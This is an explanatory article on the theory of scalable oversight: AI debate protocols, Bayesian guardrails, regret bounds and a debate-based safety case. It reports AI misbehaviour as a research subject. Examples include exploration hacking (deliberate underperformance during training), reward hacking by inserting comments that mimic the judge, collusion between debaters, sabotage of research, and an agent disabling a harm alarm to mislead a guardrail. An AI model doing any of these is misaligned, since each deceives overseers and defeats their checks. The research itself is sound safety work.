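An average-case guarantee for the tester also allows its errors to occur together. If the guarantee permits 1,000 missed faults in a million attempts, all 1,000 could fall on the version of the agent that the company deploys. Christiano's answer is to test that version 1,001 times, which works if the company knows the limit on missed faults and if some learnable tester can find the fault. He has not claimed to have proved that, and in 2018 he considered worst-case reliability one of the most likely reasons that aligning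 systems built by present methods might prove impossible.

### The debate theorem of 2018

Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) developed the proposal in *AI safety via debate* while trying to understand amplification better. Debate is a zero-sum game in which two AI systems each answer a question and then take turns making short statements, after which a judge picks the winner. The proposal relies on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie.

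The theorem is that, for any problem in PSPACE, some polynomial-time program can judge a debate of polynomial length in which optimal play gives the right answer. Without debaters, the judge can solve only problems in P. If one debater can present evidence for the judge to check, the two together can solve problems in NP. Each further reply allows somewhat harder problems, and letting the number of replies grow with the size of the question gives PSPACE. The proof is short because it relies on an older theorem that every PSPACE problem amounts to asking whether the first player can force a win in some game of polynomial length.

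Suppose a change to the payments system depends on four yes-or-no settings, and Alice and Bob are debating how many of the 16 combinations make it write a card number to a log. The right answer is five, but Alice claims four. The judge has time to run the change on only one combination. In each round, Alice must divide the combinations in half and give a count for each half, with the two counts adding up to her claim. Bob then picks the half whose count he disputes.

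| Round | Alice's claim | Her two halves | Half that Bob disputes | True number in that half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 in combinations 1–16 | 2 in 1–8, 2 in 9–16 | 9–16 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 in 9–16 | 1 in 9–12, 1 in 13–16 | 13–16 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 in 13–16 | 1 in 13–14, 0 in 15–16 | 15–16 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 in 15–16 | 0 in 15, 0 in 16 | 15 | 1 |

The judge runs the change on combination 15, sees a card number in the log and declares Bob the winner. Alice can't avoid this, because correct counts for the two halves can't add up to a false total. If she had claimed five and kept to the truth, Bob would have had nothing to dispute, so honesty is her best strategy. With 40 settings there are over a trillion combinations, but the debate takes only 40 rounds and the judge still runs the change only once. Irving and colleagues use the same method to count prime numbers.

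Bob needs unlimited computing power to pick the correct half. He has to know the true number in each half, and in general he can find it only by trying every combination. At one second per combination, 40 settings would take a single computer 35,000 years. With 300 settings, there are more combinations than atoms in the observable universe. If Bob has to guess, he will follow the lie through all 40 rounds only about once in a trillion debates. Alice needs the same power to be honest, since she has to state the right total at the start. The theorem allows for a weak judge only by assuming that the debaters have what the paper calls "arbitrary computational power".

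Irving and colleagues call the argument an analogy and discuss how it could fail with human judges, who tend to accept arguments for what they already believe. They hope that debaters who play almost optimally will be almost honest, but say this is far from a solid argument. Chance events also cause difficulty. In a debate about how thousands of customers will behave, a debater can choose an individually plausible outcome for each customer and arrive at a wildly unlikely total.

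Their one experiment used images of handwritten digits. A judge that saw six randomly chosen pixels identified 59.4% of the digits. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. The liar had to name a false digit in advance, and without that rule the figure fell to 74.4%. The debaters chose their pixels with an extensive search that had full access to the judge, so the experiment shows what debate can do when both sides play nearly as well as possible.

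### Obfuscated arguments

Beth Barnes, whom Irving hired at OpenAI, tested debate with people as both debaters and judges. Irving told 80,000 Hours that the debaters argued about the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. Barnes repeatedly found ways for a lying debater to win and changed the rules to stop them, until she found one she couldn't fix. The liar would give a long, complicated argument that sounded right but was false, and neither debater could find the flaw. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) cites 2020 work by Barnes, some of it with Christiano, as identifying this obfuscated arguments problem.

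Suppose Alice defends a dangerous change with an argument of 1,000 steps, one of which is false. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is wrong, perhaps because a similar change leaked records last year, but each step looks 99.9% likely to be true to him. If he challenges one at random, he has one chance in 1,000 of picking the false step. Otherwise the step he challenges is true, and Alice wins.

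The judge can't solve this by believing Bob when he insists that there must be a flaw somewhere, because Bob could then defeat any long argument, including a true one. The judge would see the same debate in both cases. Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that each debater could see the other's internal activity, which would make deliberate lies easy to discover. That doesn't help here either, because Alice doesn't know where the flaw is, so Bob can't find it by looking at her internal activity.

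A debater with unlimited computing power would check every step of an argument, however many there were. In UK AISI's formal description of the gap between this ideal and real debaters, a dishonest debater can produce an obfuscated argument in polynomial time that an honest one would need exponential time to refute. In theory, debate training therefore won't converge even to approximate honesty. This is a worse problem for debate as originally designed than the lack of a convergence rate, because training may be converging to the wrong limit.

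Irving believes the same problem could affect amplification and any other method in which AI systems help supervise one another beyond human ability. In 2026 he still saw no good solution, though newer debate protocols avoid the problem under extra assumptions.

### Bayesian learners

A Bayesian learner starts with a list of theories about the world, assigns each a probability, and adjusts the probabilities as data arrive. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) asks whether such a learner could act as a guardrail that blocks an agent's action when the risk of harm is too high. The difficulty is that the true risk depends on which theory is correct, which nobody knows.

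Suppose the payments agent submits a change that writes card numbers to a log, and the learner has three theories about who reads it:

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Risk of exposure if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only two trusted administrators read the log | 70% | 0.1% | 0.07% |
| A contractor reads it too | 25% | 2% | 0.5% |
| A forgotten script copies it to a public server | 5% | 40% | 2% |

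The products add up to an average risk of about 2.6%. If the third theory is true, the actual risk is more than 15 times that. Bengio and colleagues instead use the risk under the theory with the largest product as the bound, which here is 40%.

They prove that if the observations are independent samples from one distribution, and the true theory started with a probability above zero, this bound is never below the true risk after some number N of observations. The proof doesn't say how large N is, though further assumptions about the theories can provide a rate of convergence. Before N observations, an unlucky run of data could reduce the third theory's probability to 0.1%. Its product would drop to 0.04%, the second theory would have the largest product, and the bound would fall to 2% even if the script existed.

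The bounds for data that aren't independent hold with a chosen probability and get looser as that probability rises. Such a bound can hold at every moment, not only in the limit. If the true theory generates the data, the chance that its probability ever falls below δ times its starting value is at most δ. Suppose the company is sure that the true theory started with a probability of at least 1%, and chooses a δ of 5%. It can ignore every theory whose probability is below 0.05% and use the highest risk under any of the others. With at least 95% probability, it will never ignore the true theory.

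All of these results require the true theory to be on the list. Otherwise the learner settles on the theories that best predict the data, and these can be badly wrong about a rare harm. If nobody had thought of the forgotten script, the bound could never exceed 2%, no matter how much data the learner received.

### A pessimistic agent

*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) builds this caution into an agent that chooses its own actions. The agent selects world models, starting with the most probable, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then picks the plan with the best worst-case result across those models. In the log example, a β of 90% keeps only the first two theories, which have a combined probability of 95%, so the agent ignores the public server. A β of 97% keeps all three, so the agent has to plan for a 40% risk.

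An agent this cautious would rarely try anything new, so it can hand a decision to a mentor, such as a human engineer, when it estimates that the mentor might do much better. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually performs at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability that it hands over a decision falls to zero.

Their safety theorem is stronger than a convergence claim because it applies from the agent's first action onward. Designers choose a class of events and a small probability of failure. If β is high enough, then except with that probability, any given event in the class either never happens or is first caused by the mentor. The designers don't have to know which events would be harmful, so they don't have to write a formula for an event such as exposing a customer record.

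The guarantee covers only events without precedent. If an engineer acting as mentor once emails a customer's details to the wrong person, the theorem no longer rules out the agent doing the same. The theorem also assumes that the true world model is on the agent's list. Cohen and Hutter can make this assumption mild by including every world model that a computer could simulate, but then calculating the probabilities is intractable. A shorter list makes the calculation easier but is more likely to omit the true model.

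### Regret bounds

A regret bound gives a rate of convergence, which a limit alone does not. Regret is the total reward an agent loses compared with the best available policy. If an agent's regret after T changes is at most √T units, its average loss per change is at most 0.01 units after 10,000 changes and 0.001 units after a million. The maximum total loss still grows from 100 units to 1,000, and the bound can't be used to tell when the losses will occur.

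Standard regret bounds usually assume that an agent can recover from its mistakes. Cohen and Hutter cite a 2019 bound by Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment theorist, for settings where mistakes may be permanent. Low regret is a much stronger promise there. Suppose the best policy loses nothing, and an exposure costs one unit for every later change because customers never trust the company again. Over a million changes, an exposure in the first half would cost at least 500,000 units, so if the expected regret is at most 1,000 units, the chance of such an exposure is at most 0.2%.

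An agent can't learn which actions are irreversible by trying them, so Kosoy's agent needs an expert mentor. It also needs a finite set of models that includes the true one, which is hard to provide when the agent's environment is a payments company with employees, suppliers and attackers.

### Convergence claims under the three tests

Most of these claims do not apply to systems with finite computing power. HCH requires infinite resources, and the debate theorem requires debaters that no one can build. The pessimistic agent has a guarantee for every finite time, but no one can run it for broad classes of models. A regret bound with known constants is more useful, because the company can use it to work out how much loss to expect after a given number of changes.

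In the limit, amplification would be immune to distribution shift, because the model would imitate HCH on every possible question. After a finite amount of training, the model has learned only from the questions it received. UK AISI suggests continuing to train a system while it is in use, but notes that this won't make the system perfectly honest. For high-stakes uses, it also suggests averaging over many outputs so that no single answer decides the outcome. That could work for an AI reviewer, but would help less with the payments agent, whose changes go live one at a time. Bayesian learners can cope with a shift if one of their theories predicts it, although the theorem for independent data no longer applies.

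Debate is the only one of these methods that builds an adversary into its training. Its theorem covers every possible lie, but only when the honest side has unlimited computing power, and obfuscated arguments exploit that condition. A Bayesian guardrail can fail because it learns about harm from data that an agent may be able to alter. Bengio and colleagues describe an agent that steers towards situations where harm occurs but the data don't show it. If the payments agent disabled the alarm that reports exposed records, the guardrail would get no further reports of exposures and would assign a higher and higher probability to the agent's changes being safe.

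## Debate guarantees for debaters with limited computing power

Since 2023, researchers have proved guarantees for three new debate protocols, or sets of rules, that don't require the honest side to have unlimited computing power. In each, Alice defends an answer, Bob challenges it, and the debate narrows to a question small enough for a human judge.

### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, designed a protocol that is efficient for both the honest debater and the judge. Suppose the payments company has a written procedure for reviewing a large change, and that it takes 10,000 steps. Most steps are mechanical, such as listing the functions that call a given function. Others need human judgement, such as deciding whether a log message identifies a customer. A person could carry out the whole procedure, but nobody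 has the time. The debate works as follows:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
2. Bob also carries it out, and names a step that Alice got wrong.
3. The judge checks that one step, using only the earlier results it depends on.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps doesn't follow from the steps before it. Bob can find that step by doing the same 10,000 steps himself. Unlimited computing power doesn't help Alice, because every step is small enough to check directly. The guarantee is worst-case, since it covers every question and every lie. The human judge also has little to do, and the number of judgements stays the same whether the procedure has 10,000 steps or 10 million.

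The drawback is that Alice has to write out the whole argument in a form that a human could check. For the change with 40 yes-or-no settings, that could mean writing out more than a trillion results. In a later paper, the same researchers compare this to requiring a programmer to document every piece of code so fully that the documentation already answers any plausible criticism. A very capable AI system may also reach correct conclusions that have no human-checkable argument of manageable length, and the theorem doesn't cover those.

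The debaters must also predict what a human would say at every step that needs judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that AI models may not be able to do this.

People don't always agree, so a second version of the protocol lets Alice give probabilities. She might state that three-quarters of reviewers would say a log message identifies a customer. If Bob challenges this, the judge asks many reviewers, and Alice wins if the share is close enough to three-quarters. This version requires that small errors have a limited effect on the final answer. If every probability is off by at most one percentage point, the probability of the final answer must be off by at most K points, for some fixed K.

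The number of human judgements is then proportional to K² and still doesn't depend on the length of the procedure. But with K = 1 and the constants in the published protocol, the judge needs to make about 20 million judgements to settle one challenge. Each run is guaranteed only a 60% chance of giving the right answer, so the company would have to repeat the debate about 65 times and take the majority result to reach 95%. The constants suit the proof rather than practical use, and someone could surely improve them. If every step of a procedure matters, though, K can be as large as the number of steps, and the debate then doesn't reduce the number of human judgements needed.

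### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, returned to debates in which Alice splits a claim into subclaims and nobody writes out the full argument. Alice is the prover, and Bob is an estimator who only has to give probabilities:

1. Alice makes a claim, and Bob gives the probability that it is true.
2. Alice splits the claim into subclaims, and Bob gives probabilities for their answers.
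3. Alice picks a subclaim and states whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. They continue with that subclaim in the same way, until a human can judge what is left.

Alice gains points in proportion to Bob's error if she correctly identifies whether his probability is too high or too low, and loses points if she gets this wrong. In every round before the last, the error is the difference between Bob's probability for a claim and the probability implied by those he gives its subclaims. In the last round, it is the difference between his probability and the human's judgement.

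Brown-Cohen and colleagues illustrate an obfuscated argument with a very large number that is the product of two primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime. Alice can still claim that it is prime, divide the smaller numbers into ranges, and say that none of the ranges contains a factor. Finding a range that does contain one would amount to breaking a widely used form of encryption.

An estimator doesn't have to find that range, because he can express his uncertainty as probabilities. If Alice divides the numbers into 1,000 ranges and Bob has no idea which one contains the factor, he gives each of her subclaims a probability of 99.9% and her conclusion a probability of zero. To win, Alice would have to pick a subclaim where Bob is badly wrong. Since she doesn't know where the factor is either, she will almost certainly pick a true subclaim, where Bob is off by only 0.1 percentage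 points, and gain almost nothing.

The theorem states that, for any Alice, there is a Bob whose probabilities she can't tell apart from the truth, and that he needs only a limited multiple of her computing power. The bound on that multiple grows at least fourfold with each additional subclaim, because Bob has to keep track of every combination of answers. Ten subclaims contribute a factor of about a million, and 99 contribute a factor of more than 10⁵⁹, so Alice can split a claim into only a few parts at a time.

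### Stability

An estimator who can express doubt about false arguments can also use that ability against true ones. Suppose a change to the payments system is safe, and Alice proves it by going through the 99 places where customer data could leave the system. Bob gives each place a 99% probability of being safe, but insists that exactly one of them leaks. He has denied a true conclusion, yet each of his probabilities for the subclaims is off by only about one percentage point, so Alice can't gain much by correcting any of them.

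To rule this out, the protocol requires Alice's argument to be stable. A split is ρ-stable (rho-stable) if errors of at most ε in the subclaims' probabilities change the conclusion's probability by at most ρ × ε. In the example, errors of one point change the conclusion by 99 points, so ρ is 99. An argument that needs only a majority of its subclaims to be true can have a much lower ρ.

Only an honest prover needs a stable argument. If an argument is unstable, Bob can defeat it whether it is true or false. The company then loses the benefit of some correct answers, but it doesn't reward Alice for wrong ones. It can also tell when this happens, because Alice's average score stays below a known threshold.

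This is a considerable loss for the payments company, because a claim that a change exposes no records is naturally a claim about every place where the change could expose them. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that collecting several independent pieces of evidence for each judgement and taking a majority vote could provide stability. That brings back a safety risk, because if all the tests use the same unrealistic database, most of the evidence may be wrong at once, and the protocol has no way to check for this. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that existing debate protocols may not work because they lack a good way to combine correlated evidence.

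Beth Barnes, who had identified the obfuscated arguments problem, praised the technical work in a comment on the post *Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025), but thought it shouldn't change people's views of the problem much. The protocol stops a dishonest debater from benefiting from obfuscated arguments, but it doesn't help an honest debater whose true argument is just as delicate.

### The corrected theorem

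The main theorem in an earlier preprint of the prover-estimator paper was wrong because of how the preprint defined stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected the error in July 2026. The old definition used the probability of each subclaim given the answers to earlier subclaims, and required Bob's error to be small in every such case. It didn't account for errors that are small for each subclaim but occur together.

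Suppose a conclusion is true if at least 50 of its 99 subclaims are true, and 66 of them are. If Bob's probability for each subclaim is off by five points and he treats the subclaims as independent, the chance that 17 of the 66 are false is negligible, so he must still accept the conclusion. But he could instead say there is a 19% chance that a random group of 17 are all false together. His probability for each subclaim is still off by only about five points, but his probability for the conclusion is off by 19.

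The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim and allows for any correlation between errors, so ρ is about 4 in this example. An honest prover is then guaranteed an average reward of at least 1/ρ^(d+1), where d is the number of times the debate splits a claim. If ρ is 4 and there are five splits, that is 1/4,096 of the largest reward available in the final round, which is small but enough to provide a training signal.

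### An average-case guarantee against a fixed opponent

Bob's probabilities only have to match the truth on average. Suppose 10% of Alice's changes expose records and neither debater can tell which. Bob can give every change a 90% probability of being safe. He is off by 10 points on each safe change and by 90 on each unsafe one, but Alice can't exploit this because she doesn't know which is which. The outcome of a single debate is therefore weak evidence about whether a particular change is safe. The guarantee is that, at the equilibrium of training, Alice correctly answers all but a small share of questions drawn from a given distribution.

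The proof builds Bob by starting with arbitrary probabilities, finding a way for Alice to exploit them, correcting them, and repeating this until she can gain very little. This works only if Alice's strategy stays fixed throughout. If she changes it, the company may need a different Bob.

The theorem is therefore about a Stackelberg equilibrium, in which one player commits to a strategy and the other responds to it. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who sees the opponent's choice can always win, but no single choice always wins. Similarly, for every strategy Alice might use, Bob has a good response, but there may be no single strategy for Bob that is good against all of hers.

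The procedure for building Bob also needs the right answers to the questions under debate, so nobody can carry it out. It proves that a suitable Bob exists and is not too large, but training still has to find him. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice, so that he keeps up with her.

### A protocol based on sensitivity

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a worst-case guarantee for the same kind of problem. In its main example, an AI system defends a claim about statistics by citing the research literature. Everyone agrees beforehand that the claim is true if most of the relevant papers are correct and support it. There are 99 papers, and checking each one takes a lot of work.

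Suppose Alice says that two-thirds of the papers, or 66, support the claim. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't need to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of picking a paper she is wrong about.

If Alice says that only 50 of the 99 support the claim, a single error among those 50 would reverse the result. Bob has only a 2% chance of finding it if he checks one at random, and he can be certain only if he checks all 50. The protocol therefore lets him object that her argument is too sensitive to errors, and she then loses immediately. Li and colleagues consider this a natural rule for questions that depend on human judgement, where one should distrust any argument that a single mistake could overturn.

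To apply the rule to other kinds of argument, the protocol uses a general measure of sensitivity called fractional block sensitivity, which comes from the theory of how many questions an algorithm has to ask. Each subclaim gets a weight of zero or more, and the weights in any set of subclaims must add up to at least 1 if reversing all the answers in that set would change the conclusion. The fractional block sensitivity, ρ, is the smallest total weight across all subclaims that meets this condition.

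In the example with 66 papers, any such set contains at least 17 of them, so it is enough to give each paper a weight of 1/17, for a total of 66/17, or about 4. Fractional block sensitivity equals the ρ in the corrected definition of stability.

Bob also uses these weights to choose a subclaim, picking each with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false but follows from her answers, then reversing her wrong answers would change the conclusion, so the wrong answers have a total weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. Alice then has to defend a false subclaim, which she splits in turn. After d splits, a human judges the remaining subclaim, and Alice loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ.

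With five splits into 99 subclaims each, a full search must cover 99⁵ basic questions, or about 9.5 billion. If Alice claims a two-thirds majority at each split, Bob has at least a 1 in 1,024 (4⁵) chance of catching her.

| Alice's argument at every split | Errors needed to reverse it | ρ | Chance of catching a lie after five splits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most subclaims must be true, and all 99 are | 50 | About 2 | 1 in 32 |
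| Most must be true, and 66 are | 17 | About 4 | 1 in 1,024 |
| Most must be true, and 50 are | 1 | 50 | 1 in 312.5 million |
| All 99 must be true, and they are | 1 | 99 | 1 in 9.5 billion |

An honest Alice never loses, so a single loss shows that her answer is wrong. At a ρ of 4, the company needs about 3,070 debates on the same question to have a 95% chance of catching a wrong answer. This number again comes from the rule of three, with a failure rate of 1/1,024.

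The bottom row shows that the protocol offers no saving for an argument in which everything must be true. But the payments company may need that kind of argument only at the top, for the 99 places where data could leave the system. If the evidence about each place consists of two-thirds majorities for the remaining four splits, and the company sets a separate limit on ρ for each level, the same proof gives a chance of one in 25,344 (99 × 4⁴). That is practical for an important change if the majority of the evidence about each place is always right.

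### Honesty as a dominant strategy

A dominant strategy is at least as good as any alternative, whatever the opponent does. In Li and colleagues' protocol, honesty is dominant for both debaters. If Alice's answer is right and she can answer every subclaim correctly, she wins against any Bob. If her answer is wrong, Bob's random choices catch her with probability at least 1/ρᵈ, however she lies. Unlike in prover-estimator debate, Bob's strategy therefore doesn't have to adapt to Alice's. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable.

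The guarantee also holds for each question separately. In the sensitivity-based protocol, Bob has the same minimum chance of catching a lie about a rare kind of change as about any other. The payments agent could exploit an estimator on a rare kind of change even if his probabilities were right on average.

Bob's task is easier than in the 2018 protocol, where he had to know which of Alice's subclaims was false. Here he only has to understand how her conclusion depends on her subclaims. Alice still has to be able to work out whether each subclaim is true, so the protocol doesn't help an honest debater who is sure of a conclusion but can't verify the subclaims behind it.

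### The limit on black-box protocols

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do much better on the same arguments if it treats human judgement as a black box, using a human's answers to questions but no information about how the human reaches them. If every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any method that reaches the right conclusion with 95% probability needs at least 0.9 × ρᵈ human answers. For a ρ of 4 and five splits, that is 922 answers, compared with the protocol's 3,070 debates.

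A method that asks fewer questions must leave some important set of them mostly unexamined. Different answers to those questions would change the right conclusion, but the method would usually not detect the change, even with an honest Bob helping the judge. The question count includes Bob's own predictions of what a human would say, so it limits the total amount of checking rather than the hours people spend. Doubly-efficient debate can reduce the human judgements to one, but only because Bob checks the entire argument.

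All earlier theory of debate makes the same black-box assumption. Beating the bound therefore requires either a less sensitive argument for the same conclusion or some knowledge of how human judgements relate to one another. For example, if reviewers who accept one log message always accept another, one question can settle both. Computer scientists have much stronger methods for checking a computation when they can read its code, but nobody has the code for human judgement. Li and colleagues think it implausible that those methods will carry over, but leave open whether some weaker kind of knowledge would help.

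### Debate protocols under the three tests

All three theorems allow for finite computing power but require very different amounts of it. The table applies each protocol to an argument with five splits into 99 subclaims and a two-thirds majority at every split. For doubly-efficient debate, it assumes reviewers always agree.

| Protocol | Alice's work | Bob's work | Human judgements |
|---|---|---|---|
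| Doubly-efficient | Writes out about 9.5 billion answers | Checks all of them | 1 |
| Prover-estimator | Answers 495 subclaims per debate | The proven bound is over 10⁵⁹ times Alice's work | 1 per debate |
| Sensitivity-based | Answers 495 subclaims per debate, or 1.5 million in all | Calculates weights and picks at random | About 3,070 |

Splitting claims into fewer parts would make the prover-estimator figure much smaller, but 99 is a realistic number of papers.

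The worst-case theorems make no assumption about which questions come up, so they still hold after a distribution shift as long as the honest debater plays well on the new questions. The prover-estimator guarantee is an average over one distribution, so if the payments agent moves from web pages to refund code, the guarantee stops applying until Bob has learned to estimate the new kind of claim.

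Every theorem allows for an adversary on only one side of the debate. If Alice and Bob are copies of one model and both want a harmful change to go live, Bob can challenge a step he knows is correct. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) objects that debate assumes two equally able AI models, one of them truthful, and proposes protocols that use a single AI system. These protocols need a complete description of the computation at the start, and either a tolerance for some wrong answers or a special mathematical structure in the judgements. The sensitivity-based protocol is less exposed to collusion than the other two debate protocols, because an ordinary program could calculate the weights and make Bob's random choices.

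None of the three protocols protects against a judge who is reliably wrong about some kind of question. The theorems assume that human judgement is the source of truth for the basic questions, so such an answer doesn't count as an error. Even rare random errors matter in the sensitivity-based protocol. If the judge errs on one question in 1,000, an honest Alice has a 95% chance of losing at least one of 3,070 debates, so a loss no longer proves that she is wrong. Asking several people reduces random errors but not errors that they share.

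Biases can lead human evaluators to make systematic errors, as Recchia, Mangat and colleagues point out in *Confirmation Bias* (2026). They reanalysed earlier work in which simple oversight methods seemed to succeed, and found that the evaluators probably did well partly because they knew things the models didn't. That advantage shrinks as models become more capable.

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) proposes a protection that assumes judges are wrong on at most a share ε of questions, without needing to know which ones. Bob may choose any set of questions up to that share and replace the judge's answers with his own. If both debaters have unlimited computing power, Alice can then win only with an argument that would survive that many errors. Whether this works for debaters with limited computing power is still an open question.

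The share ε also depends on which questions one counts. Suppose judges are wrong about 0.1% of ordinary questions on code, all of them about unusual text encodings. A trained Alice might steer every debate towards these encodings, and the judges would then be wrong nearly every time. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* describes the same effect in research by AI agents, where optimisation shifts mistakes towards those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. The company can read its debates to find out which questions they lead to, but it would still have to assume that the judges are mostly right about those questions.

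A reader of Irving's post asked how anyone could measure ε when the questions that matter have no known right answers. One reply suggested having larger teams of experts spend longer on some of the questions and comparing the results. Another suggested raising ε until the system stops making useful progress, then lowering it slightly. That would set ε by how high it can go while the system stays useful, rather than by how often the judges are wrong. If the judges are wrong on 2% of questions but the system stops being useful when ε is above 0.5%, the guarantee doesn't cover those judges.

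## From a theorem about debate to a trained model

The debate theorems describe the best strategies in a game. A network trained by debate may never learn those strategies, or may stop using them once deployed. A company that trains such a network needs to address both risks, and it also needs a reason to believe that an agent that is right most of the time is safe enough. It can try to do this with a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

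### The debate safety case

Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, wrote out such an argument for UK AISI. Their example is an AI agent that does AI research inside the company that built it. It works for about 12 hours at a time in a data centre with no outside connection, and hands over something like a research paper. The company then resets the data centre. The main danger is sabotage, such as false results in a paper. The company has trained the agent by prover-estimator debate, and the argument that it is safe needs four claims:

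| Claim | Evidence offered | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | A proof that suitable debaters exist, and signs that training has levelled off | The debaters may have missed a better strategy |
| 2. At such an equilibrium, the agent is wrong in only a small share of cases | A theorem about the debate protocol | Human judges may make systematic errors |
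| 3. That share stays below ε while the agent is in use | The company keeps training the agent on its real work | Serious harm may come before the next round of training |
| 4. An agent with an error rate of ε can't cause an unacceptable outcome here | An estimate of how many bad actions sabotage would take | The agent may choose where its errors fall |

The theorems bear mainly on the second claim. Limited computing power threatens the first, distribution shift the third, and adversarial pressure the fourth. Buhl and colleagues conclude that the argument is not strong with current techniques.

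### Why training may not reach an equilibrium

Gradient training changes a network's parameters in many small steps, each in a direction that should raise the network's reward. In a game, the best direction for one player depends on the other player, which is also changing.

Suppose Alice's whole strategy is a number x and Bob's is a number y. Alice scores x × y and Bob scores the opposite. The equilibrium is at x = 0 and y = 0, where neither player gains by moving alone. Training starts at x = 1 and y = 0, and each step adds 0.1 × y to x and subtracts 0.1 × x from y. Each player moves in the direction that helps them, yet they circle the equilibrium and drift outwards. After 1,000 steps they are about 145 times as far from it as when they started. Smaller steps slow the spiral but don't reverse it.

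Training can also settle into a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either player, although a large one would. Suppose Bob wins some debates about the payments code by complaining that it is untidy. He would win more by tracing every variable that holds customer data, but only once he could do it reliably. While he is still learning to do this, he loses, so training pushes him back towards the complaints.

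Buhl and colleagues can point to diminishing returns as evidence that training has reached a local equilibrium. To argue that the equilibrium is also global, they cite a result that computers can quickly solve games of this type that are small enough to write out as a table. They call this weak evidence because debate is not such a game. Resolution, a non-profit that Irving co-founded in 2026, lists the same gap among its research problems. In its founding post, it describes debate as useless if its equilibria are safe but practical training can't reach them.

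Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models in prover-estimator debate. Their paper, *When Debate Fails*, describes this as the first complete test of the protocol. The models debated multiple-choice questions about long texts, and the prover and the estimator both started from a model with one billion parameters. After every round of debates, the researchers trained the estimator to give more accurate probabilities. They trained the prover after every fifth round, for up to 100 rounds. The models settled into strategies that exploited the estimator's weaknesses, or into exchanges that carried no useful information, rather than becoming honest debaters.

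Guan and Hou argue that scale alone does not explain the failure. That is hard to establish with a model this small and at most 20 prover updates, so the experiment is only weak evidence about larger models. It does show that a company can't assume training will find the equilibrium just because it set the rewards as the theory recommends.

### Exploration hacking

Exploration hacking is when a model influences the outcome of its training by not trying behaviour that would be reinforced. Buhl and colleagues consider it the main way debate training could settle before reaching the global equilibrium, though they admit this is mostly a hunch. To an outside observer, the training would seem to have simply levelled off.

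*Exploration Hacking* (Jang, Falck and colleagues, 2026) showed that models can resist training in this way. Models deliberately built to do so kept their performance low on the chosen tasks while performing normally on related ones, though monitoring could detect them. Some of the most capable current models also reasoned explicitly about holding back when they had enough information about their training. These results don't show that ordinary training produces models that resist it successfully, but a safety case has to rule that out.

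That requires evidence that the debaters are not passing up large rewards, which Buhl and colleagues call an exploration guarantee. Nobody knows how to get one. One idea is to stop training one debater, Alice, then train the other, Bob, further against her and see whether her reward falls. If it hardly does, she was probably playing close to her best. Buhl and colleagues find this problem more promising than detecting a model's hidden aims, because rewards are numbers, while aims are hard to define. But a guarantee that a model pursues its reward is useful only if the reward goes to correct answers.

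### Experiments on debate training

The second claim in the safety case compares the trained agent with an imaginary procedure that lays out every possible argument and counterargument and has a human judge the end of every branch. A theorem about the protocol can show that the agent's answers nearly match the procedure's. The company still has to argue that the procedure gives true answers. It might not if, for example, a debater uses one word in two senses in different subclaims, which prover-estimator debate does not check for. The largest worry is that human judges, or the AI models that stand in for them during training, may make the same mistakes repeatedly.

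Early experiments provide little evidence about whether the theorem applies to trained models. In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, the debaters answered questions about a short story, and the judge could see only the passages they quoted. Debate may help in this setting simply by supplying evidence the judge lacks.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the judge see the whole problem. At Google DeepMind, they trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics. One network learned to play both Alice, who wrote a solution, and Bob, who criticised it. A smaller model with fixed weights then voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's was the remaining share. For comparison, they also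 trained Alice without Bob and, separately, on the true answers.

| Source of Alice's reward | Best accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge alone | 72.6% |
| The judge, after Bob's criticism | 74.7% |
| The true answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. When Alice trained without Bob, her accuracy peaked and then fell while her reward kept rising, because she learned to exploit the judge's errors. This is known as reward hacking. She inserted comments written to look like the judge's own, and by 30% of the way through training she did so about 90% of the time. Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained against one weak opponent has the same problem, because it picks up habits that lose badly to strong players. With Bob in the game, Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak. A company that doesn't know the right answers can't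 tell when to stop training, so this stability would matter more to it than two percentage points.

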